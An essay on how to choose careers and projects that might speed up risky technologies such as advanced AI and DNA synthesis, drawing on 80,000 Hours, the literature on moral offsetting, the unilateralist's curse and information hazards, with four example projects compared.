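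The value of r depends mostly on what people would do with the extra time. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous kind. If so, losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were doing such work then, while losing a week just before dangerous AI arrives could do a great deal. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about the early years, because some problems might take 20 years to solve without advanced AI and still take 10 with it, and someone may cause a disaster before those 10 years are up. On that view, researchers need to start early, and losing any year does harm.

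A reader of *ASI existential risk* thought that AI could speed up safety research, fitting years of progress into months or weeks. If so, more safety progress may happen in the last months before advanced AI than in all the years before, and r would be highest just when companies have the most powerful tools for speeding up AI development.

Both x and d are counterfactual effects, so they shrink if another team would soon have found the same method.

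### Jobs at frontier AI companies

80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at AI companies in alignment research, preventing model theft, and writing rules for when a company may release a model. People can often do this work better inside a company, where they have access to the strongest models and the staff who build them. 80,000 Hours advises against most other jobs there, including sales, fundraising, communications and research on more powerful models, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to want the whole company to succeed. It accepts that alignment research may speed up AI, but guesses that much of this research still lowers the overall risk.

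80,000 Hours has surveyed experts on these questions three times. In one survey, published as *Anonymous advice*, it asked 22 people it knew to have a range of views whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied. One wrote that nobody had any plan for keeping advanced AI from destroying the world, and that even publishing exciting results was unacceptable. Another thought that a junior employee would probably learn enough to outweigh the harm. A third considered the label "capabilities" almost useless and preferred more specific questions, such as whether the work makes large models cheaper to train and whether the company will publish it. Two warned that people tend to adopt their colleagues' views. One of the two could imagine someone joining OpenAI to learn, making friends there and deciding that the danger was exaggerated, without hearing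 any argument that would have convinced them at the start.

One respondent also tried to estimate the harm. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021. If they all contributed equally, one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to the total, bringing AI forward by about an hour and a half for each year of work. But researchers at a frontier AI company probably contribute far more than the average author, judging by how much the company pays them.

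Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, always says no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier AI company. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with some valuable safety research. But he argues that companies put most of this research straight into their next model or use it as an excuse to keep building larger ones, and that none of it solves the hard problems. He doesn't expect a new employee to slow a company down, since a company that falls behind loses its investors. He also expects little from whistleblowers, because they need to be senior to see the important secrets, they can usually sound the alarm only once, and there may never be a single piece of evidence that convinces the public.

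In the discussion that followed, someone replied that if these companies have even a 20 per cent chance of making superintelligent AI safe, an employee who raised it to 20.01 per cent would have done something extraordinary. A critic answered with a version of the break-even rule. Suppose independent researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem given enough time, and success by either group is enough. The employee's 0.01 percentage points then matter only in the 20 per cent of cases where the independent researchers fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. If the employee also speeds up AI and lowers the independent researchers' chance by 0.0025 points, that matters in the 80 per cent of cases where the companies fail, so the overall chance falls by 0.002 points, which cancels the gain.

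The first person thought those probabilities were unrealistic. If the independent researchers had only a 20 per cent chance of success, the employee could set them back four times as much before doing net harm. And a solution found outside the companies doesn't help until the companies adopt it.

Remmelt, who opposes even safety jobs at these companies, adds that safety teams help the companies recruit idealistic staff and reassure politicians. He wanted 80,000 Hours to stop advertising such jobs so that a whole community would refuse them. 80,000 Hours replied that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some of its readers. Another reader feared that a boycott would leave the companies with only the people who worry least.

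### Faster now, or faster later

80,000 Hours gives two reasons why speeding AI up might sometimes reduce the risk. The first is that delay may allow a faster jump later. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, whatever AI companies do. If they stop building larger models for three years and then start again, their next models could use eight times as much computing power in a single step, and researchers would have no chance to study models of intermediate size.

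Remmelt objects that manufacturers expand chip production because AI companies order so many chips. The companies were buying more than Nvidia, the main supplier, could provide. This objection has become stronger as their spending has risen to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If they stopped buying, chip production would surely grow more slowly, and the jump would be smaller. There would still be a jump, because the existing chips would remain and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them.

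The second reason is that a more careful company might lower the risk by staying ahead of careless ones. It could warn others about dangers in its own models, use those models for safety research, and set an example. 80,000 Hours believes Anthropic set such an example in 2023 by publishing rules for handling more dangerous models, after which OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own. But outsiders can't easily tell which companies are careful. In 2024 several senior members of an OpenAI safety team resigned, reportedly because the company had not given the team the computing power it had publicly promised, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

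A careful company also has to be willing to stop, for example by not releasing its strongest model if tests show that the model is hard to control. But 80,000 Hours points out that commercial pressure pushes all of these companies to build more powerful models quickly.

Solving the model's safety problems would then bring its release forward, perhaps by months. A researcher who makes the model safe may still do far more good than harm, because the danger is much greater than it was with early chatbots. But one who only gets it through the company's tests would bring the release forward just as much while removing very little of the danger.

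The company could also keep the model for internal use only, but that would not make the model safe. This might not slow AI progress much either, since the company could still use the model to help build the next one.

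## How can someone choose projects under this uncertainty?

A safety researcher whose work might bring forward the release of a dangerous model still has to decide where to work next year, as do the engineer with the cheaper DNA and the programmer with the popular tool. None of them can wait for economists and philosophers to agree about the pace of progress. People who think about careers and science policy have proposed several rules for choosing in the meantime, but each gives bad advice in some cases.

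### Avoiding work that speeds up the danger

80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work if one of its main effects is to bring forward transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world drastically) while nobody knows how to build it safely. People can often apply this rule without estimating probabilities. Training larger models on more data probably breaks it, because greater scale has driven much of the recent progress in AI, but building an application on an existing model probably doesn't.

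The rule works badly when a job has two large effects. A biologist who learns to grow viruses faster for vaccines has sped up a dangerous technology, but may still have made the world safer. 80,000 Hours accepts that the rule isn't always decisive. Such cases require the break-even rule, which depends on the estimates that the simple rule was meant to avoid.

Clancy would pursue faster science and lower risk separately, without worrying much about how they interact, apart from "some likely rare exceptions". A reader of his *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* suggested that separate efforts work if the harm one does to the other's goal is small compared with what direct work on that goal can achieve. For example, someone who wants a career with a lot of travel and also wants to limit carbon emissions should probably fly and donate to clean technology, because the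 donation can cut emissions by more than staying at home would.

If a research project adds 1 unit of risk and a safety project of the same cost removes 20, a funder should pay for both. If the research adds 30, the safety project can't offset it. Mirror bacteria look like one of Clancy's exceptions, since nobody could sensibly build them to speed up drug research and rely on a separate team to contain them. Pairing research with safety work also suits a funder better than an individual, who can't do both jobs at once.

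### Choosing what looks good on many views

Someone can also prefer work that helps whether AI arrives in three years or thirty, and whether or not future people count as much as we do. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would prevent ordinary flu and also slow an engineered pandemic. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons for this preference. A project may have more ways to go terribly wrong than wonderfully right, so people may underestimate the harm. And people who do things that look good from many moral perspectives find it easier to get help from others.

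But this rule can favour mediocre projects. Suppose one project is worth +2 on each of three equally plausible views, while another is worth +50 on two of them and −1 on the third. The rule favours the first, although the second is worth 33 on average. A strict version would also rule out nearly everything. Even work on clean air would fail if we included the view that early human extinction would be a net gain. The rule is most useful for choosing between projects that seem about equally good on average.

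### Doing harm and paying to undo it

A founder could instead do whatever work is most useful or profitable, and donate enough to offset the harm. MichaelDickens estimated the cost of this for AI subscriptions but left open whether offsetting is morally acceptable. Philosophers have studied that question mostly for carbon emissions.

Barry and Cullity (2021) imagine someone whose boat trip releases a toxin into a river, causing one expected death from cancer downstream. If the boater also runs a machine that removes the same amount of toxin, the trip seems permissible. But removing the toxin doesn't excuse the trip if the people downstream had already paid the boater to do it, because the boater owed it to them anyway. Barry and Cullity also think the trip is wrong if the boater instead pays a neighbour to cancel a similar one, even though the river ends up no dirtier than if the neighbour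 had gone and the boater had stayed home.

In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey agrees about the neighbour if no such machine exists, because the boater would then be using someone else's bad intentions as an excuse to do what nobody may do. But suppose the boater could either run the machine for $100 or pay the neighbour $100 to stay at home. Berkey finds it implausible that the trip would be permissible in one case and wrong in the other, when the people downstream are equally safe in both.

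A donation to AI safety research mostly makes other people's systems less dangerous, so it is closer to compensating for harm than to removing it. A founder who had already promised 10 per cent of their income to AI safety can't count that money as compensation for new harm.

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson take a stricter view. They imagine an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to fire safety to save at least as many people elsewhere. They argue that the donation doesn't make the fire permissible, because it helps different people, and that most carbon offsets have the same flaw. Releasing carbon in one place and planting trees in another changes the weather in different ways, so some people die who would otherwise have lived.

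They also show that it is hard to accept such offsets only for small wrongs. Suppose a donation can make up for one small wrong, and a larger donation can always make up for a wrong that is very slightly worse. If we repeat this step often enough, we conclude that a large enough donation can make up for arson. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to name a point at which a negligible difference in wrongness determines whether a donation can make up for the wrong.

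Existential risk is unusual because it threatens everyone. If a founder raises the risk of extinction slightly and a donation lowers it by the same amount, each person's chance of survival stays the same. Byrne defends this general kind of offsetting in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*. John and colleagues answer with the example of a mercenary who fires into a crowd and then throws in a bulletproof vest. From the mercenary's point of view, each civilian is as safe as before, but the shooting was still wrong. The example seems to count less against offsetting by a founder, who isn't trying to kill anyone.

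A simpler objection is that people can usually make the donation without doing the harm. John and colleagues allow an exception when the harmful act earns the money, though they expect such cases to be uncommon and doubt that they count as offsetting. For founders and highly paid AI staff, however, the potentially harmful work usually does earn the money. It then matters whether the donations would do much more good than the work does harm, and whether the person will really give the money away.

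### Refusing to do serious harm

80,000 Hours advises against a career that directly causes serious harm, even if the person expects to do more good overall. It compares such a career to killing one person and using their organs to save five. It adds that people may overestimate the benefits, and that a similar but harmless job is often almost as good.

Most people would still make exceptions. Oskar Schindler protected 1,200 Jewish workers by running munitions factories for the Nazis. 80,000 Hours' rough impression is that many people would accept a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times as large. People who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, and people with stricter principles might require 1,000. For harm that is only a side effect, 2 to 5 times might be enough.

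80,000 Hours considers someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to a charity that distributes malaria nets. It estimates that the donation does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans, while an average finance job might cost the rest of the economy about $70,000 a year. The benefit would then be 57 times the harm, but many people would still want to know how the job causes that harm, because winning money from other professional investors is much easier to defend than selling people mortgages they can't afford.

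Nobody can confidently calculate such a ratio for a tiny chance of catastrophe. A business that adds a one-in-a-billion risk of human extinction causes eight expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, and a large company could easily add that much risk without anyone noticing. If a risk that small counts as serious harm, the rule forbids a great deal of ordinary business, but otherwise it provides little guidance on the risks that worry people most.

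### When several people could do the same thing

All these rules leave the decision to one person's judgement, which is especially risky when several people could do the same thing and it takes only one of them to make it happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even if everyone means well, the person who acts will tend to be the one who has overestimated the benefits the most. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

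Suppose several laboratories could each publish a dangerous result, and the true value of publication is −1. Each laboratory makes its own honest estimate of that value, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its estimate is above zero, so each has a 16 per cent chance of publishing by mistake.

| Laboratories that could publish | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
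|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one does | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% | 97% |

If five laboratories voted and accepted the result, the chance of publication would fall from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent, because three of them would have to make the same mistake. In 1974 American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. They agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following February.

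People who can't consult each other can imagine how a vote would go, or require a larger expected benefit before they act. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and the threshold rises to 1 in a group of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who know how fallible they are can largely avoid the problem.

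Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that lone dissenters have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may simply remember the successes better, and that scholars in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons. They add that one person can also wrongly block a good project, so their argument does not always favor doing nothing.

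The argument matters a lot for releasing an organism or publishing a method, because nobody can take either back, but little for a project like a payments service, which people can copy, regulate or close down. Anyone who finds a promising but untried project that would be irreversible should ask whether other people have already considered and rejected it.

### When publishing helps the wrong people

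In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information might be specific, like the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or a general idea. According to *Types of information hazards*, drawing attention to information that is already public can also add to the risk.

In 2017 the virologist David Evans announced that his team had recreated the extinct horsepox virus. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity expert, notes that the team ordered the genetic material by mail and reportedly spent $100,000. Horsepox is closely related to the eradicated smallpox virus, so a method for making horsepox might help someone make smallpox. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred does something the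 others thought it better not to do. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall are less worried. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, they conclude that making such viruses remains technically difficult even for people who have read the published work, which limits who could misuse it.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends that scientists think about these dangers before the research starts. They should then compare how much a result would help well-meaning people and how much it would help attackers, and release it in the way that most favours well-meaning people. Security researchers do this when they report a software flaw privately to the people who can repair it. In biology, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in the checks on DNA orders not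 to prove it by making something dangerous.

### Should anyone make a career of preventing catastrophe?

In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, the writer Alexey Guzey argues that someone whose job depends on a danger has a reason to keep believing in it. He cites Patrick McKenzie's remark that people should make a problem someone's project if they want it solved, and someone's job if they don't.

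Guzey also thinks that attention to a danger can help bring it about. He cites Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and thinks that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent opponent of building advanced AI, probably did more than anyone else to speed up its development. Yudkowsky's warnings made people notice AI and helped inspire Altman to start OpenAI. Guzey also regrets that talented people spent their careers worrying when they might have cured diseases.

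Guzey makes an exception for a giant asteroid due to hit Earth in ten years, because people would deal with it and then move on to other things. But some dangers have no end date. An engineered pandemic could start in any year, so somebody has to keep watching for one, just as towns keep firefighters between fires. The worry about biased judgement is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to people who earn a living building AI and would rather believe it is safe.

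Guzey's argument is a better reason to choose certain kinds of safety work than to avoid all of it. A tool for screening DNA orders can be tested to see whether it catches dangerous sequences, and its builders can use their skills elsewhere once it works. It is harder to tell when someone whose job is to warn the public has succeeded.

### Four projects compared

Someone might be choosing between a mobile payments service in a poor country, a system that answers customers' questions using a bought AI model, a cheaper DNA synthesiser, and a tool that detects new diseases in wastewater.

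| | Payments service | AI customer service | DNA synthesiser | Disease detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it speed up? | Trade and saving | AI, very slightly | Both helpful and harmful biology | Responses to outbreaks |
| What comes earlier relative to what? | Almost no change | Stronger AI, minutes earlier relative to safety work | Attack or defence, depending on order checks | Defence relative to attack |
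| What happens if one declines? | A rival probably comes later | A rival builds much the same thing | A rival may sell a machine without checks | Perhaps nobody builds it for years |
| What does one gain for later? | Money and business experience | Skill with AI, perhaps money | Expertise and a say in safety standards | Contacts in public health |
| Which answer is most in dispute? | Whether growth helps the long run | Whether earlier AI is good or bad | How much cheap DNA helps attackers | Whether officials would act on a warning |

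The payments service is the easiest to judge. 80,000 Hours assumes that a dollar does at least 20 times as much good for people about 100 times poorer than the average American. If the customers are that poor, saving them $1 million a year in fees does at least as much good as giving average Americans $20 million a year.

The dispute about growth hardly matters for this decision. If the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and grows by 3 per cent, an extra $1 million of output a year brings later growth forward by only about ten seconds. The service is worth building unless the founder could do something much better.

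The founder of the AI customer-service company can be fairly sure that paying AI suppliers about $2 million a year would bring AI forward by minutes. The founder can also be fairly sure that rivals exist, and since a rival would probably pay a similar amount, the founder's own effect is even smaller. Nobody can be sure whether this small speedup does good or harm. 80,000 Hours lists companies that build AI products without pushing towards transformative AI as alternatives to frontier AI companies. The answer would change if the company began training powerful models of its own.

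The DNA synthesiser is clearly safer with order checks than without them. It is much less clear how much danger a lower price adds. If DiEuliis and colleagues are right that skill is the main obstacle, even free DNA would be of little use to most attackers. But if AI supplies the skill, the price of DNA and the checks on it matter more.

The defence that a rival would otherwise sell an unchecked machine is weaker than it seems, because an attacker could still buy the rival's machine. The engineer's checks protect people mainly if they become standard or compulsory, so the project looks much better if the engineer also works towards that. It would also be wise to consult biosecurity specialists before launching, because several companies could make such a machine and the most optimistic will probably go first.

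The detector looks worth building on nearly every view, because it would help against natural outbreaks too. Governments are slow to buy, so fewer people are likely to build one, and if someone turns the project down, it could go undone. But a warning two weeks earlier won't save anyone if the health ministry spends those two weeks waiting for confirmation. The builders should also avoid publishing a list of the diseases their tool misses.

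One criterion in *Saying No In The Age Of Coding Agents*, one person's list for choosing projects, is whether a question needs an answer now or could wait 6 to 12 months, when better AI will probably have at least halved the cost of answering it. Waiting could make sense for the detector's software, but an agreement with a health ministry takes time however good the software is, so the builders should start with the agreement.

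These answers assume that one person could do all four jobs equally well. Someone who runs a payments company very well but knows no biology might do more for disease detection by donating part of the profits than by working on it directly.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

The answers can change after someone takes the job, and so can the person's ability to judge them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to try to build superintelligence yet. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like.

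Carlsmith says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants to. He also intends to leave if he decides that joining was a mistake. He plans to manage his finances so that he can afford both to leave and for his Anthropic shares to lose value. One reader thought the essay made a complete case against taking the job and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently.

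Carlsmith's condition about writing is more useful than his promise to leave if he changes his mind, because other people can count his essays, while the job may affect what he believes. He expects this problem and plans to stay in touch with people who hold different views. In a discussion of his essay on another forum, one commenter argued that he in particular should refuse shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Another replied that a warning can be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's financial interest.

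Pay can keep people in a job after they have stopped believing in it. 80,000 Hours says that AI companies often reward staff for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some people leave later than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI financially pressured departing employees to promise not to criticise it. The work can also change gradually. Some companies have suggested that people who applied for safety jobs try out for other roles instead. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping savings and friends outside the company, and judging its intentions more by its spending than by what colleagues say, since most of them joined because they believed in the company.

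Before the first payday, it helps to write down the conditions for leaving, in terms that a friend outside the company could check. The engineer might resign if the company sells a synthesiser without order checks. The founder of the customer-service company might refuse any sale to a frontier AI company, and write that into the investor agreement while there is still time to negotiate. The detector's builders might stop if no health agency has acted on any of their warnings within three years. A safety researcher at a frontier AI company could arrange to show the list every six months to someone who owns no shares in the company.
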